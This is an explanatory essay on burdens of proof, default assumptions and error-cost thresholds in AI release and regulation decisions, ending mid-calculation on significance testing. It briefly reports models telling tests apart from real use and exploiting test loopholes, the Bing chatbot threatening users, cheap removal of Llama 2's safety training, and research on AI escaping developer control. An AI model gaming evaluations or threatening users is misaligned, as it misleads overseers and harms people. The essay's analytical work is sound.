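# Burdens of Proof and Default Assumptions in AI Risk Decisions

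## What burdens of proof and defaults are

A burden of proof is the duty to establish a claim, and the party that bears it loses if nobody establishes the claim. A default is the action a decision-maker takes, or the belief they act on, when the evidence does not settle a question. Both ideas have been used longest in law. People who make decisions about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) also depend on them, often without naming them, because evidence about what an AI system can do arrives slowly and they have to decide before they have it.

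*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial bearing on whether an AI model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work, without guidance, through tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had the internet, and the other half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed the core tasks, as did four of the 77 who also had AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from AI users succeeding about a quarter as often as the others to 2.6 times as often, so the result offers little reassurance. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices solved biology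 problems at a computer, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. The first trial was too small to show how much of that advantage would carry over to a laboratory.

For models of that generation, then, we do not know the answer. A developer who releases a finished model anyway acts as if the answer were no, and one who holds it back acts as if it were yes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early risk introducing useless or harmful rules, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Developers can also take a middle course, as several did in 2025 when they could not rule out that new models would help novices and released them with extra protections.

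### Frontier models and their release

The models at issue are general-purpose, meaning one system can write software, answer medical questions and draft letters. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable of these at a given time. To *release* a model is to make it available to others. The developer can offer access through a website or a paid connection, which it can monitor and shut off, or it can publish the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall published weights, so a mistaken release of that sort is permanent.

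Before a release, developers usually run *dangerous-capability evaluations*, which test whether a model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. Many developers have also published a safety framework, a set of if-then commitments in which the company promises stronger *safeguards*, such as filters that block questions about dangerous pathogens, if a model reaches a stated level of ability, called the *capability threshold*. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. Developers report the test results in a *system card* (some say *model card*), the document that accompanies a new model and describes its uses, abilities and safety features. It is often the only place where an outsider can learn what a company did when its tests left a question open.

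### Why a court cannot answer "maybe"

Courts often have to decide cases in which the facts are uncertain. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, observes that a court cannot end its work with a "maybe": the accused goes to prison or goes free, and a child at risk leaves the family home or stays. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, explain that a judge may not decline to decide by declaring *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear". Even if a judge could decline, nothing would change for the party who had asked the court to change something, just as if that party had lost. Legal systems therefore have rules that determine which side bears the consequences when a fact is not proven.

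A burden of proof also requires a *standard of proof*, which is how strong the evidence must be before a claim counts as established. English-speaking legal systems mostly use two standards. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which Ross reports some people put at roughly 90 per cent confidence. In most civil cases, such as contract disputes, a party need only show that its claim is more likely true than not. The right standard depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, such as convicting an innocent person or acquitting a guilty one in a criminal trial.

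The burden of proof alone can decide a case, as it did in *Schaffer v. Weast*, a Maryland dispute that the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2005. Brian Schaffer had learning disabilities, and his parents thought the school district's plan for him was inadequate, so they moved him to a private school and sought the cost from the district. After a three-day hearing, an administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden, and ruled for the district. A federal court then held that the district bore the burden. The administrative judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence in "equipoise", or evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. Years later, the Supreme Court held that the side seeking relief bears the burden, so the parents lost.

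### Producing evidence, persuading, and presuming

In the same opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted a legal handbook's description of "burden of proof" as one of the slipperiest legal terms, partly because it has covered two separate duties. The *burden of production* is the duty to come forward with evidence, and it can shift from one side to the other during a case. The *burden of persuasion* determines who loses if the decision-maker remains unconvinced after all the evidence is in. It is clearer to use "burden of proof" only for the burden of persuasion, as the Court did.

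The burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuasion can fall on different parties. A law could require a developer to hand over all its test results, but require a regulator to convince a court that the model is dangerous. A developer that handed everything over would have done its duty. If the results were inconclusive, the regulator would lose, even if it could have done little to make them clearer.

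A *presumption* is a claim that people treat as true until someone produces enough evidence against it. Crummey (2025), in *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics*, describes the presumptions that courts use as practical instructions for how to proceed until someone meets a particular burden of evidence. The presumption of innocence is a familiar example. Many other presumptions apply only after a party proves a basic fact. For instance, if a party proves that she posted a correctly addressed letter, the court presumes that it arrived. The opponent can *rebut* the presumption by producing evidence that the letter did not arrive, but loses the point if they produce none.

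Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, a presumption shifts only the burden of production; the burden of persuasion stays with the party that had it originally. The amount of evidence needed to rebut a presumption varies. The Hawaii State Legislature's definition for commercial law requires evidence that would support a finding against the presumed fact, which is more than a bare denial. Lawyers also disagree about whether a presumption keeps any effect after contrary evidence comes in. On one view it disappears, whereas the Indiana Rules of Evidence give it continuing effect.

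That last disagreement also applies to AI. Suppose a company presumes that a model built much like its predecessor has no new dangerous abilities, and then a tester gets one alarming result. If the presumption bursts, the company goes back to weighing the evidence it has. If the presumption still carries weight, it may outweigh the test result even though nobody ever tested it.

### Defaults, beliefs and the status quo

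A default is different from a *prior probability*, which is how likely someone thinks a claim is before seeing new evidence. The two can point in opposite directions. A blood bank holds back every donation until it passes its tests, although the staff know that nearly all donations are clean. Their prior probability of infection is tiny, but their default is to treat the blood as infected. Similarly, someone can think a new model is probably harmless and still want the developer to hold it back pending tests, so telling them that it is probably harmless does not address their concern.

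Undecided people also have no neutral option. When a company committee adjourns because test results are inconclusive, it still affects whether the model is released, though its members may feel that they have taken no side. Adjourning releases the model if the launch goes ahead on the planned date unless the committee objects, but stops the launch if the committee has to sign off first. Someone chose which of these procedures to use, perhaps years earlier and for administrative convenience.

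Many defaults preserve the status quo. The US law behind the Schaffer case, for example, has a "stay-put" rule that keeps a child in the current placement while the dispute lasts. Other defaults change the status quo. The US Department of Labor used to apply a "true doubt" rule to benefit claims by coal miners with black lung disease and by injured dock workers. Under this rule, the claimant won when the evidence was evenly balanced, so a tie led to new payments. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994).

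With AI, it is often unclear what the status quo is, so supporters and opponents of releasing a model can both sincerely claim to be asking for no change. Before release, no one outside the developer uses the model, which suggests that holding it back changes nothing. But a company that releases a new model every few months, and has customers waiting for the next one, will see a delay as a departure from normal practice.

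### When absence of evidence counts

The *argument from ignorance* is the mistake of concluding that a claim is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it. In debates about AI, some people conclude that a model cannot help make a weapon because nobody has shown that it can, and others conclude that it can because nobody has shown that it cannot. A default is a way of acting while the question stays open, and it supports neither conclusion. Problems tend to arise later, when people remember the action as a finding. A company that released a model because nobody had proved it dangerous did not learn that the model was safe enough. If it later cites the release as a precedent for the next model, it is treating the default as evidence of safety.

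Finding nothing can be good evidence that there is nothing to find, depending on how likely the search was to succeed. A person who looks out at the driveway and sees no car learns that the car is gone. But a contact lens on a lawn is easy to miss, so failing to see one is very weak evidence that it isn't there.

The laboratory trial lets one put rough numbers on this. A study's *statistical power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. So few participants finished the core tasks that, by the later calculation of Hong and colleagues, the trial had only about 36 per cent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a rise from 6.6 per cent of people to about 12. If AI really did double the odds, then, the trial would still have come up empty about 64 times in 100. If AI made no difference, it would have come up empty about 95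 times in 100, on the usual allowance of 5 per cent for false positives. Someone who began by thinking a doubling and no effect equally likely should, after the empty result, put the chance of a doubling at

0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 0.40.

So the result lowers this person's probability from 50 per cent to 40. A trial with 90 per cent power to detect the same doubling would have lowered it to about 10. This calculation is crude because it uses only the lack of a significant difference in the main outcome and ignores the rest of the data, in which AI users did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. But it shows that the trial was some evidence against a doubling, though weak. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result to estimate the worst case at the frontier.

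### Reversing the default

We can test whether the evidence or the default determined a decision by keeping the evidence the same and reversing the default. If the decision changes, the default determined it.

In a hypothetical case, a company's review panel must judge whether a model passes a capability threshold for helping novices, and it requires 90 per cent confidence before it counts anything as shown. The company's default could be to release the model unless someone shows that it passes the threshold, or to hold it back unless someone shows that it falls below.

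In the first case, 36 of 40 untrained volunteers who use the model complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure, compared with two of 40 who work without it. The panel is 97 per cent confident that the model crosses the threshold. Under the first default, the company holds the model back because someone has shown the danger. It also holds the model back under the reverse default, so there is no need to argue about the burden of proof.

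In the second case the figures are seven of 40 with the model and four of 40 without, and the panel puts the chance that the model exceeds the threshold at 35 per cent. This is too low to show danger to the required standard, so under the first default the company releases the model. The 65 per cent chance that the model does not exceed the threshold is also below the 90 per cent required under the reverse default, so under that default the company holds the model back. It would be misleading to record in the minutes that "testing supported release", because the same results would have supported a delay equally well.

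The standard of proof controls how often the default decides. Write *p* for the probability that the model passes the threshold and *s* for the standard, with *s* at one half or above. Danger is shown if *p* is greater than *s*, and its absence is shown if *p* is less than 1 − *s*. The default decides for any value from 1 − *s* to *s*. With a standard of 90 per cent, that range runs from 10 to 90 per cent. With the civil standard of "more likely than not", the default decides only an exact tie, which is why the U.S. Supreme Court could remark in the Schaffer case that the evidence will be evenly balanced in very few cases. Requiring strong proof before anyone acts on any claim about AI therefore leaves more decisions to the default. Lowering the standard has a drawback too. Under the civil standard, the company in the second case would release the model under either default, despite a 35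 per cent chance that it is over the threshold.

The test works only if the standard of proof stays fixed while the default changes. Otherwise, nobody can tell which of the two altered the outcome. The assessment of the evidence can also change, as it did in the Schaffer case, where the judge called the evidence "close" the first time and evenly balanced the second. Over a longer period, the burden affects what evidence exists. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that school districts might put more resources into preparing their evidence if they bore the burden. Similarly, a developer has much more reason to pay for a trial larger than 153 people if it must show that a model is safe enough before releasing it than if it may release the model while the question is still open.

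## How the costs of error set the evidence required

The hypothetical panel judging whether a model would help novices required 90 per cent confidence before it counted anything as shown, but it could as easily have chosen 80 or 99. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, provides a way to derive the figure from the harm that each kind of mistake would do. The mistake can be a *false alarm*, which means restricting or delaying a model that was safe enough, or a *missed danger*, which means releasing a model that was too dangerous or keeping it in use.

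### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a company can only release a model or restrict it, and let *p* be the probability that the model is too dangerous to release. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, meaning how much worse restricting a safe model is than releasing it. Let *M* be the cost of a missed danger, meaning how much worse releasing a dangerous model is than restricting it. Correct decisions have zero cost by definition.

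If the company releases the model, it has made a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so the expected cost (the average over many such decisions) is *p* × M. If it restricts the model, it has made a mistake only if the model is safe, and the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × F. Restricting is the cheaper choice when

*p* × M > (1 − *p*) × F,

which rearranges to

*p* > F ÷ (F + M).

When the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which is the civil courts' standard of "more likely than not". The legal scholar John Kaplan applied the same reasoning to juries in 1968. In a criminal trial, the false alarm is convicting an innocent person. William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. The threshold for conviction is then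 10 ÷ 11, or about 91 per cent. If a missed danger is the worse mistake, as most people think it is with AI models, the threshold for restriction falls below one half.

A single threshold sets both who bears the burden of proof and how strong the proof must be. Restricting a model whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 per cent amounts to requiring the developer to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that the model is safe enough. A threshold of 90 per cent amounts to requiring a critic to show danger with 90 per cent confidence. Arguments over who should bear the burden are therefore often arguments about F and M. Under this rule, the hypothetical panel that put the chance of danger at 35 per cent would restrict the model if it thought a missed danger more than about 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm.

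### The same evidence, opposite decisions

Suppose 5 per cent of models of a certain kind are too dangerous to release. A developer has a test that catches 60 per cent of the dangerous ones and clears 90 per cent of the safe ones, and the test finds nothing alarming in the newest model. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would be dangerous and 950 safe. The test would miss 20 of the dangerous models and clear 855 of the safe ones. So the chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous is

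20 ÷ (20 + 855) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 per cent.

The company's security officer thinks a missed danger would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm. That makes the threshold for restricting the model 1 ÷ 100, or 1 per cent, so the officer should want it restricted. The product manager thinks a missed danger would be 20 times as bad, which makes the threshold 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8 per cent, and should want the model released. They agree about the prior probability, the quality of the test and the result, so reviewing the data again would not settle a disagreement that is only about how bad each mistake would be. Restricting the model becomes the better choice when a missed danger is more than about 43 times as bad as a false alarm.

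The test flags 30 of the 50 dangerous models and 95 of the safe ones, so an alarming result would raise the probability that a model is dangerous to 24 per cent. The table shows what someone should do after each result, and without a test.

| M as a multiple of F | Threshold | No test (5%) | Clean result (2.3%) | Alarming result (24%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | Release | Release | Release |
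| 20 | 4.8% | Restrict | Release | Restrict |
| 99 | 1% | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |

The test can change the decision only for someone who puts M between about 3 and 43 times F. A company whose managers put M outside that range can run the test, publish the result and truthfully announce that it tested the model, even though no result would have changed its decision.

The threshold also depends on whose costs go into the formula. Suppose the security officer's ratio is right for society as a whole, but the developer would bear the whole cost of a false alarm and only a tenth of the cost of a missed danger, because the rest falls on strangers. The developer's own threshold is then about 9 per cent instead of 1, and it would release the model without testing it, even if everyone at the company were careful and honest.

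### What waiting is worth

Decision-makers can often also find out more before deciding. The value of doing so depends on whether the new information could change the decision.

Without a test, the product manager does best to restrict every model, which costs 0.95F on average because 950 of every 1,000 models are safe. With the test, the manager can release the models that come out clean and restrict the others. Over 1,000 models, 20 missed dangers at 20F each and 95 false alarms at F each cost 495F, or about 0.5F per model. The test therefore saves about 0.45F per model, and the manager should accept any delay for testing that costs less than that. The same test is worth nothing to the security officer, who would restrict the model whatever the result. The officer needs a test that catches at least 83 per cent of dangerous models while still clearing 90 per cent of safe ones. A test that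 caught 90 per cent of dangerous models would save the officer about 0.36F per model.

"Waiting for evidence" can also mean either holding a model back or leaving it in use. If a company waits to release a model that is in fact safe, the people who would have used it lose out. A legislature that waits before regulating leaves the public exposed if any model already in use is dangerous.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

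The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a choice is irreversible and better information is coming, it is worth giving something up to keep the other choice open, even for someone who is not averse to risk.

The product manager's case shows how. The chance of danger after the clean result is 2.3 per cent, which is below the 4.8 per cent threshold, so the simple rule approves publishing the model's weights. Publishing at once carries an expected cost of 2.3 per cent of 20F, or about 0.46F. Now suppose the company could first offer the model for a year through its own servers. If the model is dangerous, suppose the year has an 80 per cent chance of revealing this in time to switch the model off and hold the harm to 2F. Otherwise the company publishes the weights and the full harm follows. The expected cost is then

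0.023 × (0.8 × 2F + 0.2 × 20F) ≈ 0.13F.

The year of hosting is worth about 0.33F, and the company should publish at once only if the loss from delay would be greater than that. The threshold rule does not account for this value because it compares releasing only with restricting permanently.

Publishing weights also affects the probability of danger, because other people can remove the developer's protections. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's large model Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. A developer who plans to publish weights should therefore estimate how dangerous the model is without its safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly lists as a priority testing for the worst misuse before release by deliberately retraining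 the model to do harm.

The US government took a different approach in 2024. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, its National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the models and act later. Monitoring leaves the government free to restrict future models, but it does much less about weights already on thousands of computers. The policy is therefore sound only if the first dangerous model comes with some warning or does limited harm.

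Restrictions can also be hard to undo. A law may stay in force after the reasons for it are gone, and changing it cannot save patients who have already died for lack of a better diagnosis. Irreversibility therefore favours the option that is easiest to change later, usually a hosted release or a restriction with an end date, and rarely a permanent ban.

### Inductive risk

This section has so far assumed that scientists supply *p* and someone else supplies F and M. Some philosophers of science doubt that anyone can separate the two jobs.

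In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be, he argued, depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, we want much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Since accepting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work, Rudner concluded that making value judgments is too. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*.

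Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who have to act. One hypothesis may bear on many decisions, and no single standard suits them all. People may need more confidence that a batch of vaccine is free of live virus if it is for children than if it is for animals, and the scientist who tests the batch may not know how it will be used.

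AI developers would do well to report their estimates of the probability of danger. If a company reports a 2.3 per cent chance of danger, the security officer and the product manager can each apply their own threshold. They can't do this if it reports only that the model "does not pose a significant risk", because the company has already applied a threshold for them and withheld the probability.

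Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that a scientist who states a probability also accepts a hypothesis, that the probability is that number. Jeffrey disagreed that having a degree of confidence means accepting a hypothesis about it. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) strengthened the argument by looking at the choices scientists make before they have any probability to report. Its main case was research on dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting a borderline slide as a tumour makes a false alarm more likely, while not counting it makes a missed danger more likely.

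People who test AI models also have to judge borderline cases. A model may describe a dangerous procedure correctly except for one step, and the testers have to decide whether that counts as success. Suppose the developer in the worked example starts counting such answers as successes, so that its test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models but clears only 75 per cent of safe ones. A clean result then leaves a 1.4 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, instead of 2.3 per cent. Jeffrey could answer that the testers should publish the raw scores and let readers set the pass mark. That would help a good deal, though not with dangers the testers never thought worth measuring.

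A recent review shows how much such choices can affect a conclusion. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies bearing on whether AI systems could escape their developers' control. Three of the reviewers scored the quality of each study separately and settled differences by majority vote. They rated it "weakly implausible" that models have "situational awareness", roughly an understanding of what they are and what circumstances they are in. Under stricter scoring the rating became "highly implausible", and under more generous scoring it could become "weakly plausible". To their credit, Uuk and colleagues publish these alternative results, but they also stress that their grades describe the strength of the evidence and are not probabilities. The grades therefore cannot be used in Jeffrey's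 division of labour, in which scientists supply a probability and a policymaker compares it with F ÷ (F + M).

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting on possible dangers when the science is uncertain. It grew out of German environmental law in the 1970s, and its many versions differ mainly in what they require once someone has identified a plausible danger.

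The *weak* form of the precautionary principle only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures. This permits precautions without requiring them, and people who want a precaution generally still have to justify it. It is also consistent with the threshold formula, which requires certainty only when missing a danger would do almost no harm compared with acting on a false alarm.

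The *strong* form moves the burden of proof. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature said in 1982 that an activity should not go ahead if its possible harms are not fully understood. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and environmentalists issued in 1998, put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. In 2002 the legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguished two strong versions. Unless the proponent shows there is no appreciable risk, one requires the best available protective technology and the other prohibits the activity. Applied to AI, the first would let a developer release a model whose risks are uncertain with the best safeguards it can build, and the second would prohibit the release. The most extreme versions of the strong form ignore F, so the threshold drops to zero and any possibility of danger is enough.

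Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) and earlier work that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk of serious harm. Forbidding nuclear power can mean burning more coal, which also threatens health and the environment. Strict approval rules keep dangerous drugs off the market but also keep useful ones from sick people. Sunstein thought people fail to notice this problem because they look at only some of the dangers, typically those that are vivid or come from something new. The same problem arises with an AI model that finds security flaws in software. Releasing it may help attackers, and holding it back may leave defenders with flaws they could have fixed.

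Defenders of the precautionary principle have mostly answered its critics by narrowing it. The philosopher Daniel Steel applies the principle to precautions too, so it does not justify a ban that would create a danger as serious and as well supported by evidence as the one it removes. Nassim Taleb and colleagues keep the strong form only for harms that could spread everywhere and end in ruin, where no later gain makes up for the loss. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would apply the principle only when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, some outcomes are unacceptable, and people would give up little by taking precautions. Sunstein also accepted a special principle for catastrophes.

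A trigger of this kind can decide a court case. In a 2006 case, a local council in Sydney had relied on the precautionary principle to refuse a mobile phone mast that residents opposed. The judge held that the principle applies only where there is both a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and scientific uncertainty about it. The mast's emissions were far below the safety standard, so the judge found no such threat and the phone company won.

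These replies answer Sunstein's objection to the principle when only one choice risks catastrophe. But people who want AI to move faster also warn of catastrophes from delay, such as years of avoidable deaths from disease or a hostile state gaining the lead. If we take both sets of catastrophes seriously, limiting the principle to catastrophes doesn't tell us which choice to make, and we have to ask how likely each one is and how much the precaution would reduce that risk. If we think one set is much less credible than the other, the principle can still guide us, but the decision then depends mostly on our judgement of credibility.

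### The dispute over waiting

In AI policy, the same argument is called the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* warned that if AI abilities leapt suddenly, waiting might make it impossible to reduce a risk. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, adds that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. Either choice can therefore lead to a mistake that is hard to undo. Neither edition quantifies the harm from either mistake.

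Waiting helps only if the evidence gets better, and it may not do so by itself. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. As a result, a developer could run more tests each year and learn less from them.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan for making highly capable AI safe, rejects waiting to observe harms before responding as unworkable when the harms are severe. It also accepts that precautions taken on thin evidence are more likely to backfire. It therefore proposes working on some risks now and deferring others until there is more evidence about the AI abilities they depend on. This assumes that the deferred risks will become apparent before they do damage, which the plan expects only if safety research speeds up along with everything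 else. By the plan's own reasoning, the case for deferring would fail if research on AI abilities sped up and safety research did not.

The call for "evidence-based AI policy" comes from people who fear costly rules aimed at imaginary dangers. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, Arvind Narayanan and 15 others argued that policymakers should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal" policies. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to keep to existing regulation until people understood the *marginal* risk of AI, meaning what it adds to the risk from existing computer systems. Governor Gavin Newsom also appealed to evidence when he vetoed a California AI safety bill in 2024.

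A demand for strong evidence makes sense when F is large compared with M. A rule that is expensive and hard to repeal has a large F, so Bommasani and the others have a point about highly committal policies. But a large F alone does not justify a high standard of evidence, because the harm the rule might prevent may also be large.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue against setting a high bar for evidence. They argue that the existing evidence understates the danger for three reasons. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what they can easily measure. A technology can also look safe until it fails, as the space shuttle Challenger did through nine successful launches. The three also compare today's calls for more evidence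 with those of the tobacco industry in the 1960s and of opponents of climate policy around 1990, who kept asking for more research while the harm continued.

The comparison with tobacco shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that those who make the demand about AI are doing so, and in tobacco's case the evidence of harm was already strong. The point about disclosure is more useful because it gives a reason to adjust *p*. If companies are more likely to publish reassuring results than alarming ones, readers should raise their estimate of *p* somewhat, though it is hard to say by how much.

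The absence of a disaster so far calls for similar care, because it is very weak evidence of safety. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an article on open-weight models, warns against mistaking it for evidence of safety, but that warning goes slightly too far. Suppose we think there is a 5 per cent chance that published models are dangerous, and that if they are, a catastrophe has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year. After two years without a catastrophe, we should lower our estimate of the chance that the models are dangerous from 5 per cent to about 4.5 per cent.

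Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by forbidding a release. *Process* regulation limits how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess their risks, let outsiders test them or report incidents. Thin evidence may be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule produces the missing evidence. If the alarm proves false, the result is some unnecessary paperwork, which they call practically negligible compared with the risks. Some critics worry that process rules lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers.

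This is largely right, but as the worked example shows, information has value for a decision only if some possible finding would change it. A government that collects risk assessments but has neither the staff to read them nor the power to act on them is in the same position as the security officer whose test result makes no difference. Casper and colleagues partly address this by proposing that the public and the courts also see the documents, so that a regulator is not the only one who can respond.

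The two camps are now fairly close on process rules. In 2025 Bommasani, Narayanan and others urged governments to encourage testing before release, require more public disclosure and protect outside researchers. They acknowledged that tobacco companies had used inconclusive studies to hold off regulation. The remaining dispute is mostly over the evidence needed for substantive rules and how long it is safe to wait for it.

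Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the fullest recent argument that there is time. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, and that this will determine how quickly AI has its effects. The claim goes back to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also write that slowing change can provide valuable time, but that protecting the status quo for its own sake blocks real benefits, and they give resistance to self-driving cars as an example.

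If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace, regulators can gather evidence before most of the harm occurs, and waiting to regulate does less harm than their critics suppose. This is plausible for effects that pass through institutions, because a hospital cannot replace its diagnostic staff in a week, and a government can watch what happens and respond. It is less plausible for harms that need nobody's cooperation, such as a criminal using a model to break into a company's network. The argument about slow institutions therefore bears on M for some dangers and hardly at all for others, so a single decision about whether to wait is likely to be wrong for one group or the other. Kapoor and colleagues also want early warnings of AI automating AI research, and they call for much more work on society's ability to absorb harm.

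### Acting without a probability

Some participants reject estimating *p* at all. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), which Casper and colleagues quote, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from highly advanced AI "is not meaningful" because there are no past cases to check the estimates against. They also argue against the precautionary principle and for staying noncommittal.

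They are right that such estimates are poor. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is much more worried about loss of control than they are and still calls the science of that risk "nascent". Companies report how their models score on tests of good behaviour, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk, even over months.

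The formula can still help when the probability of danger is uncertain. Suppose experts will say only that it lies between 0.5 and 8 per cent. If a missed danger is twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 33 per cent, which is above the whole range. If a missed danger is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1 per cent, which is below the whole range. In both cases, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. It matters when the threshold falls inside the range, as it does for both the security officer's ratio and the product manager's.

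In those cases the decision-maker needs a further rule, and the choice of rule can decide the outcome. A cautious person might use the top of the range, 8 per cent, and restrict. Another common rule is to choose the option whose worst possible mistake is smaller. This leads to restriction whenever M is greater than F, just as if we thought danger as likely as not, which seems odd when we have said that we do not know the probability. A third rule is to decline to regulate on speculative estimates, which in effect treats the unknown probability as below the threshold. Someone may have good reasons for that, such as a general fear of government overreach, but the lack of data is not one of them, because there is also no data showing that the risk is small.

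Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, suggest relying less on *p*. They point out that we may know AI systems can help with some kinds of cyberattack without being able to estimate how much more frequent or severe attacks will become. They describe a guide that advises governments to build resilience by reducing weak points, limiting how far harm can spread and keeping the ability to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues also want resilience to be central to AI policy.

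Resilience lowers M, which raises the threshold. If better backups and faster repairs cut the cost of a missed danger from 99 times F to 20 times F, the security officer's threshold rises from 1 per cent to 4.8 per cent, and the officer can agree to release the model without any new evidence about it. But resilience costs money, and a government choosing between hospital stockpiles and network security will need at least a rough idea of which danger is more likely. Resilience also helps little against a harm from which there is no recovery.

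Strong evidence may never come for the worst dangers. Uuk and colleagues observe that a responsible researcher cannot set up realistic conditions for an AI system to escape human control and see whether it does. They advise regulators to expect different evidence for different kinds of risk. This is reasonable, because requiring evidence that no study could produce amounts to deciding never to act. The danger is that anyone with an untestable fear can ask for the same allowance. Uuk and colleagues limit this danger by recommending sustained investment in better testing rather than dismissal of the risk or short-term alarm.

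People who disagree about how soon evidence will arrive can still agree in advance how to respond to it. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public bodies specify which abilities or patterns of incidents would automatically trigger stricter access controls or a suspension. Xavier also proposes that they sort uses of AI partly by how easily a mistake can be reversed. Xavier has not tested the scheme in practice. It relies on someone noticing the warning sign before the harm is done, and public bodies cannot use it to suspend a model whose weights are already public.

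## What a test that finds no danger shows

The worked examples so far specified how often a test catches a dangerous model, but reports on real tests seldom give that figure. Instead, many testers report finding no "statistically significant" effect, and readers easily take this to mean that the model is harmless. The phrase comes from a statistical procedure that starts from the assumption that there is no effect, and in a small study that default can decide the result.

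### The default inside a significance test

A *significance test* starts from a *null hypothesis*, usually that the thing under study makes no difference. The researcher calculates the *p-value*, which is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one in the data. If the p-value falls below a cut-off, by convention 5 per cent, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and calls the difference significant. Otherwise the null hypothesis stands. "No effect" is therefore the default assumption, and the burden of proof falls on whoever believes there is an effect.

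This works well for new drugs, because the company wants to show that its drug helps, and a trial too small to detect the benefit will probably fail to prove its case. A trial of *uplift* measures how much better people do a task with a model than with the tools they already had. Here the effect is the danger, and the developer would rather not find one, so under the same test the developer benefits from running a trial that is too small.

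Suppose 50 people attempt a task with the internet and another 50 also have a model. Suppose too that 5 per cent of people succeed without the model and that it doubles this to 10 per cent. The standard error of the difference between the groups is

√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 50 + 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.052.

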